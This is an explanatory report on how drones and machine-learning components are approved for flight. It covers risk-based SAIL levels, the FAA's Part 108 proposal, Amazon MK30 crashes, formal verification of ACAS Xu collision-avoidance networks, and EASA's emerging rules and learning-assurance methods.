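Any operation above ground class 7 needs conventional certification. A delivery drone over a suburb might start in ground class 6, which means SAIL V if crewed aircraft are rare. A sufficiently well-proven parachute could lower the ground class by two, which would bring the operation down to SAIL III.

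The SAIL determines how strictly the applicant must meet a list of safety objectives in areas such as design, maintenance and crew training. "Integrity" refers to how much safety a measure provides, and "assurance" to how good the evidence for it is. For some objectives at the lower levels, the applicant can declare compliance, while outside assessors are involved at the higher levels.

Each higher SAIL level corresponds very roughly to a tenfold lower rate of losing control of the drone, with SAIL III at about one loss per 1,000 flight hours. That rate would be far too high for an airliner, but it can be tolerable for a small drone. In a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, a tenth of them outdoors, an area of five square metres contains 0.001 people on average. If a falling drone would hit anyone within an area that size, about one crash in 1,000 would hit someone. One crash per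 1,000 flight hours would then mean about one person hit per million flight hours.

The main argument for proportionate approval is that an authority can accept a drone that crashes fairly often, and demand much less evidence, if the crashes rarely hurt anyone. The argument could fail if the same drone flew over a crowded street festival, where the chance of hitting someone could be hundreds of times higher with no change in the drone's reliability.

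In July 2026 the Irish delivery company Manna received the first SAIL III Mark Certificate from the UK Civil Aviation Authority. The certificate covers the aircraft, and a separate authorisation covers its operations, according to the company's announcement, *Manna Becomes First to Receive a SAIL III Mark Certificate* (sUAS News, 2026). Marshall, a company the authority has approved for such work, led the technical assessment. When Manna applies to fly somewhere new, it will not need the same level of technical assessment again, so the authority can concentrate on the place and the operation.

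That saving could be considerable. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes assessors searching through rules, guidance and national interpretations for the evidence they need to make a decision. But a certificate for the aircraft alone can't establish whether it is suitable for the next neighbourhood where it will fly. Reviewers of each new operation have to identify anything there that the earlier assessment did not cover.

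The Sydney manufacturer Carbonix reached SAIL III the same month for a long-range fixed-wing drone that inspects pipelines and power lines. Australian Flying's *Sydney drone company achieves Australian-first certification milestone* (2026) attributes the result to years of work with the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, Australia's regulator. Carbonix has since obtained approvals to fly across the Surat Basin, a gas-producing region of Queensland about the size of Belgium.

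Manna delivers to people's homes, while Carbonix flies long distances over mostly rural land, so the same level can cover quite different dangers. The published accounts of both approvals leave out the hours flown and the failures recorded, so an outsider can't work out a failure rate for either drone.

### The Part 108 proposal

In the United States, most commercial drones must stay within sight of a pilot or observer unless the FAA grants the operator individual permission. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace these case-by-case decisions with general rules for flight beyond visual line of sight.

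Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes a proposal that would let manufacturers obtain an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a type certificate if they meet standards for design and testing. Industry bodies would write these standards, and the FAA would decide whether to accept them as means of compliance. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the operating company, which would appoint a supervisor for its operations and a coordinator to watch over each flight. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

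The FAA suggested a minimum of 150 failure-free hours of flight testing. By the 3/*n* rule, this would only rule out failure rates above one in 50 hours, or one in 200 flights for a drone making 15-minute deliveries. The true rate could be far lower, but 150 hours would not be enough to show that. The eventual standards could require more testing.

The proposal also allows drones much larger than the M2, weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) and flying at up to 87 knots. A drone at both limits would have about 600,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 200 times as much as a fully loaded M2 at cruising speed. The argument that crashes seldom hurt anyone is much weaker for a drone of that size. The proposal therefore requires larger or faster drones to operate under a stricter certificate, and it tightens the limits as the population below increases.

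But population density is a poor guide to the risk of a mid-air collision. The proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that crewed aircraft often fly low over some sparsely populated places. A drone there could bring down an aeroplane even if it injured nobody on the ground.

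The right-of-way rules have caused the most argument. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions around airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots' groups want to keep the existing rules and require drones to avoid every aircraft. Some drone manufacturers reply that aircraft that do not broadcast are too hard to detect, and that more crewed aircraft should carry transmitters.

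Part 108 has not taken effect. The FAA sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that week that the text was not public. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 8 December, the day after the deadline, that the review was continuing. The final rule may differ from the proposal on any of these points, including the 150 hours.

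### The accidents of Amazon's MK30

Amazon has made deliveries with its current drone, the MK30, since late 2024. The 2022 D&R criteria apply only to the older MK27-2, and the FAA stated then that Amazon would have to apply again for any other model. The MK30 entered service through an exemption and operating approvals. The MK27-2 criteria therefore do not show what the FAA examined on the MK30, but they show what kind of testing the FAA considered sufficient, which can be compared with the accidents.

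In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reported the following May, citing National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents, that the drones' lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, had given false readings in the rain. The software registered a landing and stopped the propellers while the drones were still high up. An update had made the false readings more likely. The MK30 also lacked the contact switches that had confirmed a landing on the older model, although Amazon disputed that removing them caused the crashes.

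Pendleton illustrates why flight hours on earlier software or an earlier model are weak evidence. A long clean record for the MK27-2 would have come from drones with the contact switches, and a record for the MK30 before the update would have come from drones running the less error-prone software. D&R testing also has to cover rain if the company wants approval to fly in it. Repeating all of those tests after the update might have revealed the fault, which was in fact found at a test site, where nobody was hurt.

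In October 2025 two MK30s struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, again within minutes of each other. These pairs of crashes show another weakness in the arithmetic, which treats failures as independent. Worn motors fail more or less independently, but drones running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so a fleet with a perfect record can have several accidents in an afternoon.

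The most recent crash happened on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, just after the drone had delivered a bottle of shampoo to a back garden (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*). The drone hit a cable while climbing away and lost a propeller, according to an online incident register (The Machine Record, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*). Amazon said nobody was injured. Federal regulators have opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*), and the NTSB is also looking into the crash (Aviation Week, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*). Neither agency has given a cause, so it's too early to say whether a software or sensor change contributed.

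Under the MK27-2 criteria, a collision like this during testing would have counted as a failure. But the criteria required a specific test of obstacle detection and avoidance only if Amazon requested approval for that feature. ALPA wanted the feature to be compulsory. The FAA replied that there were several ways to reduce the risk of collision, and that the pilot had to be able to redirect the drone around a moving hazard. Relying on the pilot could work for an approaching helicopter that the pilot knows about, but it is much less convincing for a thin cable above a garden, particularly if the pilot is responsible for 20 drones.

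Supporters of proportionate approval can fairly point out that the Huntington Woods accident resulted in a damaged drone, a garage roof that needed inspecting and a brief power cut. They can also argue that flying drones in service is the fastest way to find such problems. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations provided data for later safety rules. No test programme would include every cable in Michigan, and an accident with a small drone is a relatively harmless way to learn about one.

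The cable accidents raise some doubt about how quickly the learning happens. An Amazon drone had already hit an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, also while leaving a customer's garden. A similar accident a year later doesn't prove that Amazon failed to learn from the first, because the company may have flown many more deliveries in between and reduced the accident rate per flight. Judging that would require knowing the number of flights, the software version and the surroundings for each period.

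More flying hours would not fully answer the objection that past reliability is weak evidence of sound decisions. A motor that has run for 3,000 hours will probably run for another hour, because the work will be much the same. For software, however, 3,000 hours of safe routes show only that it can handle the situations it has encountered. If most of those flights were over the same few hundred gardens, another 3,000 hours there would add little evidence. The FAA addresses part of the problem by requiring tests on a range of routes and in the worst combinations of conditions. But the company draws these from its own description of the operation, so the tests will probably miss any hazard that nobody thought to include in it.

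## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and formal proof

A flight record covers only situations the drone has already encountered. Formal verification aims to cover the rest by proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. Engineers have long used it on conventional software, including parts of operating systems. For neural networks, a favourite test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

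ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn. It has five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

### Replacing the table

The designers calculated in advance the best advisory for a very large set of situations and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that this is too large for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. They first used a single network, then replaced it with 45 smaller ones, which give an answer faster and need less than 3 MB in total.

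ACAS Xu has 45 neural networks and selects one based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values. The selected network takes five inputs, which are the intruder's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives each advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights, so the 45 networks contain about 600,000 numbers, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

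A computer can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite. A network also gives answers for the values between those entries. Katz and colleagues report that this sometimes makes the network better than the table, but it also allows mistakes between the tested points. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for a network.

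### Turning a question into inequalities

To prove a property of a network, an engineer first writes it as limits on the inputs and outputs. One property Katz and colleagues checked is that the network should never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The inputs are limited to cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

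The tool then searches for a violation, which here means an input within those limits for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. If it finds one, the engineer can run that input through the network and see the mistake. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input within the limits.

The hidden units make the search hard. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. If the engineer knew whether each sum was positive or negative, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could quickly determine whether they allow a violation. The basic approach is therefore to split each unit into two linear cases, "on" for a positive sum and "off" for a negative one. At exactly zero, both cases give the same result.

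Suppose a toy network takes the distance *x* to an intruder, in kilometres, and calculates a turn score *y* from two units:

*a* = ReLU(3 − *x*), *b* = ReLU(2*x* − 5), *y* = *a* + *b*

The drone turns if the score *y* is at least 1, and it should turn for any intruder within 4 km. A tester who tries 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 km gets scores of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 3, so the drone passes every test. A proof tool instead searches each of the four combinations for any distance *x* from 0 to 4 km that gives a score below 1.

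| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Where this applies | Score | Can it be below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | *x* up to 2.5 | 3 − *x* | Yes, if *x* is above 2 |
| On | On | *x* from 2.5 to 3 | *x* − 2 | Yes, if *x* is below 3 |
| Off | On | *x* from 3 to 4 | 2*x* − 5 | No |
| Off | Off | Nowhere, as *x* would have to be above 3 and below 2.5 | 0 | No |

The drone would ignore an intruder anywhere between 2 and 3 km away. At 2.5 km, for example, the score is only 0.5.

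Each unit can be on or off, so adding one doubles the number of combinations. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

Most combinations never need checking. If the question about the toy network concerned only intruders within 2 km, 3 − *x* would be at least 1 and 2*x* − 5 at most −1, so unit *a* would always be on and unit *b* always off. In the one remaining combination, the score is 3 − *x*, which never falls below 1, so the property holds.

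Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, tightens limits in this way throughout the search. It also delays splitting units into cases. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, then adjusts the numbers to repair the mismatch, and splits the unit only after five repairs. The researchers found that after the tool had split about 10% of the units, the tightened limits often determined which case applied to each of the others.

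### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all of the networks and some on only one. The times below are totals for the checks that finished.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
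| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unfinished | – |
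| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated by 1 | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 6 hours |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex produced an input for which the network's output did not match the table the network was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

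They also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. The same weakness made one driving network steer into a guardrail when an image was slightly darker. For one input, Reluplex found that changing the values by no more than 0.05 each could alter the advisory, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. Such a proof covers only inputs close to the one tested. The researchers could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

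### Faster tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tool first quickly calculates limits that are certain to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. If even those limits satisfy the property, the tool has dealt with every combination at once. If they don't, it splits the problem and tries again on the parts, using a graphics processor to handle many at the same time.

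The toy network shows why this saves work. For distances from 0 to 4 km, each unit's output lies between 0 and 3, so a crude estimate puts the score between 0 and 6, a range too wide to show whether the property holds. But unit *a* gives at least 1 from 0 to 2 km, and unit *b* gives at least 1 from 3 to 4 km. The tool can therefore discard both ranges and search only between 2 and 3 km, where the violation is. Splitting the inputs rather than the units works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu.

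The 2026 competition included an expanded set of 186 checks based on the ten ACAS Xu properties. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding violations in 47, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The original checks had taken from seconds to days, and some had never finished. Faster computers account for part of the improvement, but checking a single decision is largely a solved problem for networks of this size.

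Networks that process images are harder to verify because they have thousands of inputs instead of five. In a set of 60 problems chosen to include many difficult ones, the best tool solved 38. Even when a tool succeeds, it usually proves only that small changes to one image won't alter the network's answer. It doesn't prove that the network recognises every pedestrian, since nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are pedestrians.

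The tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which won again, had one such answer, while another tool had 955 because of a late bug. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch these errors, and eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which Stanley Bak, one of the organisers, and his colleague Doug Wehbe made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck had no wrong answers in the main part, but a certification authority would still need a reason to rely on it.

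Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them at every step, so an input very close to a limit can satisfy a property in the proof and violate it on the aircraft. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against accumulated error did not guarantee a correct result. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because the old allowance for rounding could, in principle, have let two contradictory answers both count as correct.

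### From one decision to a whole encounter

A proof about one advisory does not guarantee that the drone will avoid a collision. ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the distance and direction that the network receives next. The next advisory might correct a poor one before it does any harm, and a series of individually reasonable advisories might still lead to a crash. Closed-loop verification checks the whole cycle of network and aircraft.

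*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop proofs for two simplified systems, created because parts of the real family were not public. Bak and Tran then analyzed the 45 prototype networks over their full range of speeds in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

The analysis makes assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. The analysis checks once per second for a collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

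Bak and Tran worked backwards from possible collisions. They divided all of them into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. If not, they discarded that history as impossible. They repeated this step until they ran out of possible histories or reached a starting position. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks.

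The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When the researchers replayed these encounters without rounding, the aircraft also collided under the original networks. In one case, a slow ownship began turning as soon as the intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the ownship would have been safer without the system, which turned it back into the intruder's path as it was moving clear.

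They then restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers the closed loop, but its lower speed limit is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises. It also doesn't automatically carry over to the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, just below the proven range, the original networks allowed a collision.

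These results apply to an early prototype, not to any version of ACAS Xu now in use. Because the same networks had satisfied most of the checks in the 2017 study, the results show that the earlier proofs had established little about safety.

### Model checking a software pilot

Some autonomous systems make their main decisions with readable rules instead of a network. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues study designs in which a program called a rational agent makes the decisions a pilot used to make. The agent chooses actions based on explicit beliefs and goals, so it can give a reason for each choice. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) argue that engineers can therefore use model checking to prove that the agent will always make the correct decision. A model checker automatically checks whether every possible run of a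 program satisfies a written property.

A small example shows what this adds to testing. Suppose a drone's agent follows the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the battery is low, fly home.
2. If an intruder is near, turn right.
3. Otherwise, continue the task.

The engineer wants the agent to turn right whenever it believes an intruder is near. The model checker tries all four combinations of beliefs and finds that the agent flies home instead when the battery is also low. Swapping the first two rules fixes this.

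But a model checker can also examine sequences of decisions. If the engineer checks whether a drone with a low battery always flies home eventually, the new version fails. The checker finds an endless run in which an intruder is always nearby, so the drone keeps turning right and never starts for home. The engineer could exclude that run by assuming that every intruder leaves, but the program does not control air traffic.

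The proof also concerns what the agent believes. If the camera misses an intruder, the agent has no reason to turn, and it satisfies the property by continuing its task. Fisher and colleagues propose giving the agent a description of how its parts should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor has failed. A sensor that reports wrong values on schedule is often harder to detect.

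### What a proof takes for granted

Choosing the property is often harder than proving it. Bak and Tran note that no system can guarantee the obvious property for ACAS Xu, that the aircraft never collide, against a faster intruder that is trying to hit the drone. Engineers have to settle for something weaker, and they can easily choose badly. Thirty-five networks violated property 2, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, which meant the property was too strict.

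Property 3 has the opposite weakness. It applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn would move the drone sideways only about 22 feet. The property is useful for catching absurd answers, but a network that satisfies it still could not keep the aircraft 500 feet apart.

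More complicated requirements also have to keep their meaning when they are translated between different parts of a system. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. One part has to recognise a pedestrian in the sensor signals, another has to decide to stop, and a third has to apply the brakes. Engineers may be able to verify each part, but combining the results into a proof of the whole requirement is much harder because they describe the parts in different terms (pixels, decisions and forces). Someone also has to specify what the vehicle should do when it can no longer meet the requirement. If its brakes weaken, it could brake earlier, avoid hazardous roads or stop altogether, and a monitor that detects the problem cannot by itself determine which is right.

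The ACAS Xu proofs take distance and direction as given, so they don't cover whether the sensors measured them correctly. Even a valid proof about Watchkeeper's protective manoeuvres would not have prevented the crash of the drone with the blocked airspeed sensors.

The model may not match the world either. Fisher and colleagues think no finite model can describe the real world accurately, and expect any simplified version to be wrong in some way. Leahy and colleagues note that many autonomous systems build their own picture of their surroundings as they operate, and that it isn't clear how to verify it. They call for methods to detect when a model no longer matches the system or its environment, which existing monitoring techniques were not designed to do.

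Defenders of formal proof can reply that testing depends on most of the same assumptions but often leaves them unstated. A simulation also needs a model of how aircraft move and what sensors report. Writing a proof at least requires people to state these assumptions, so that others can challenge them. And if a system fails with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, that is enough to show it has a problem, even without a more realistic model.

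The defenders also have evidence that proof tools find faults that simulations miss. Bak and Tran repeated the old test of 1.5 million simulated encounters 100 times, using random starting positions and speeds. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, each set of 1.5 million averaged 0.07 collisions, so a tester who ran one set would have about a 93% chance of seeing none. In all 150 million of these simulations, collisions occurred only when the ownship was flying at 343 feet per second or slower, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

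This is a strong argument for using proof tools to look for faults, but a weaker one for approving a system, because an authority also needs to know how often a fault would matter. The backward search shows that a collision is possible, but simulations based on realistic traffic can estimate how likely it is. An earlier study that allowed for errors in sensing and control estimated the chance of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000.

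Bak and Tran suggest that rounding the inputs could help with certification. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a very large table, so a computer can check every entry, whatever the network's size or design. The drone would still need to store only the small network. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly, and the method only works when there are few inputs, so it could suit a collision-avoidance system but not a network that processes camera images.

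## European rules for machine learning in aircraft

Proof tools can check many properties of a small network with five inputs, but they are not yet much use for a network that interprets camera images. Manufacturers want to use such networks anyway, but DO-178C, the process standard for ordinary airborne software, allows them only where a failure would do little harm. European regulators and an international committee are therefore trying to write the missing rules.

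EASA publishes two kinds of document on machine learning. Its concept papers, which aren't law, explain what evidence the agency expects to ask for, so that manufacturers can prepare. Its notices of proposed amendment (NPAs) are drafts of new regulatory material, open to public comment. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a process standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. If regulators accept it, manufacturers could use it for learned components as they use DO-178C for other software.

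| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for AI that assists people or works with them | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and more kinds of AI | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed March 2026 |
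| Second NPA | Applies the general requirements to each area of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Process standard for machine learning | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA (2026) described the first three in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet issued the second proposal or responded to the comments on the first.

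The process standard is also late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, now lists 31 December 2026.

For now, EASA therefore handles applications one at a time, with special conditions based on the concept papers. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would benefit from a settled route to approval.

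### How much authority the AI has

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share decisions with people. The descriptions below draw on EASA's September paper and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of Issue 03. The drone examples are only illustrations.

| Level | Who decides | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A person, with help in perceiving the situation | Marks other aircraft on the remote pilot's screen |
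| 1B | A person, with help in choosing what to do | Suggests routes around a storm |
| 2A | The AI acts towards the person's goal, under supervision | Flies around the storm while the pilot watches |
| 2B | The AI and the person share a goal and work as a team | Divides a search area with the pilot and revises the plan |
| 3A | The AI, with a remote person who can step in when alerted | Makes deliveries and calls the pilot if a sensor fails |
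| 3B | The AI alone | Makes deliveries with nobody supervising |

There is also a Level 0, for AI that analyses information in the background without influencing a decision.

An unmanned aircraft can be at any of these levels. If a remote pilot makes every decision and a neural network only highlights traffic, the system is at Level 1, even though no one is on board. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 system could still be critical if the pilot has no other way to notice an approaching aircraft.

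NPA 2025-07 covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. Issue 03 extends EASA's guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA 2026, June announcement).

This is awkward because the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. According to mefby's summary, Issue 03 proposes two solutions. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the AI. Remote oversight depends on the AI, or something attached to it, detecting when a person needs to intervene. Delegated oversight doesn't rely on a distant person's attention, but someone has to show that the overseeing system is reliable.

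Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a score for how well it does. Earlier guidance concentrated on supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the correct answers. A supervised network can be tested on a fixed set of examples, but a program that learns to fly by reinforcement learning partly determines which situations it meets, since turning left leads to different situations than turning right. Evaluators therefore have to check whether the simulated scenarios were varied and realistic enough, as well as whether the program did well in them.

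The first issue of ED-324 excludes reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis, due in June 2027, of what the standard would need to add to cover it. A company that uses reinforcement learning to train software to fly a drone will therefore have EASA's ideas to work from before it has an agreed process.

Approvals at the higher levels may be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. These dates are secondhand, and progress in AI could easily make them obsolete.

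### Learning assurance, from conditions to training

Learning assurance is EASA's extension of development assurance to data, training and trained models. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough, generalises and is robust. A model generalises if it works on inputs that were not in its training data, and it is robust if it keeps working despite small disturbances.

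Conventional development follows a V shape. Requirements go down one side to detailed design, and tests come up the other. EASA and the ED-324 committee add a second V for learning, which makes a W. In the committee's version, the first V produces a trained and verified model, and the second puts that model into the aircraft's software or hardware.

Suppose a delivery company trains a network to decide from a drone's downward-facing camera whether a garden is clear of people. The drone lowers its parcels slowly on a cord, so the hazard analysis puts the function at level C.

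The company first states the conditions in which the network has to work, which EASA calls the **operational design domain**. This description is more detailed than the operational domain, which covers the whole system. "Daylight, up to 120 metres" may be enough for the drone as a whole, but the network's description also needs to include the kinds of surface it will see and the height of the sun, because long shadows can look like people.

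The domain partly makes up for the missing links between requirements and weights. A reviewer can't trace the answer "clear" to a written rule, but can check whether the image came from conditions the company declared and tested.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applies this step to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, much as ACAS Xu does. The framework produced a more detailed operational design domain than earlier ones for the same use. Such detail can matter a great deal because Bak and Tran's proof for the ACAS Xu prototype held only within a narrow range of speeds, a limit that a description such as "cruising flight" would leave out. The DLR result concerns only how well the domain is described, and the network may still handle some situations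 within a detailed domain badly.

**Data.** The company next writes requirements for the accuracy, completeness and labels of its images, and checks that the images meet them. The images must also represent the declared conditions, and even a large collection may not. If wet gravel at dusk appears in one delivery in 10,000, a random collection of 120,000 images will contain about 12 examples, and the company would have to photograph more.

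Engineers then divide the images into three separate sets. They train the network on the first, use the second to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep the third for the final test. Machine-learning engineers call the second the "validation set", which has little to do with validation in certification. If near-identical photographs of one garden are in both the first and third sets, the network can pass the test by memorizing the garden.

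**Training.** The company records how it produced each version of the network, from the raw images to the final weights, so that an investigator can trace a fault to its source. If the company wants credit for the training process itself, it has to qualify the training tools. EASA prefers companies to rely on those tools as little as possible and to concentrate the evidence on the finished network. NPA 2025-07 would not allow safety-related AI to keep learning in service, because that would change what the authority had approved.

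### How many test images are enough

EASA's guidance calls for measurable limits on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs. One simple limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. Suppose the network's true error rate is *p*, and the company measures a rate of *q* on *n* independent test images. The chance that the two differ by *ε* or more is at most

2e^(−2*nε*²)

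To keep this chance at or below *δ*, the company needs

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Estimating the error rate to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence means setting both *ε* and *δ* to 0.001. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6, and dividing it by 0.000002 gives a requirement of about 3.8 million images.

| Margin of error | Images for 95% confidence | Images for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
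| 0.01 | 18,400 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| 0.0001 | 184 million | 380 million |

Extra confidence is fairly cheap, but a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many images.

Hoeffding's inequality requires many images because it holds for any true error rate. A company with an excellent network can use fewer. If the network made no mistakes on about 6,900 independent images, the company could rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 with the same 99.9% confidence. The 3/*n* rule for flight hours uses the same reasoning at a lower confidence level.

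The 3.8 million samples must be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second collects that many images in about 106 hours, but neighbouring images are almost identical. If each delivery provides only one independent sample, the company needs 3.8 million deliveries. The calculation also holds only if engineers use the test set once. If they keep retraining until the score on those images improves, they gradually fit the network to the test set.

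Even a perfectly conducted test measures a network's error rate only for data like the test data. Suppose wet paving appears in 1% of the test images, and the network is wrong on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The company accurately measures an overall error rate of about 0.3%. It then expands to a rainy city where half the deliveries are over wet paving, and the error rate rises to about 10%. The network has not changed, and the drone has stayed within its operational design domain, which already included wet paving. The domain lists which conditions are allowed, but the error rate also depends on how often each one occurs. Separate error rates for wet and dry paving would have revealed the problem, but the company would have needed to recognize that wet paving might matter.

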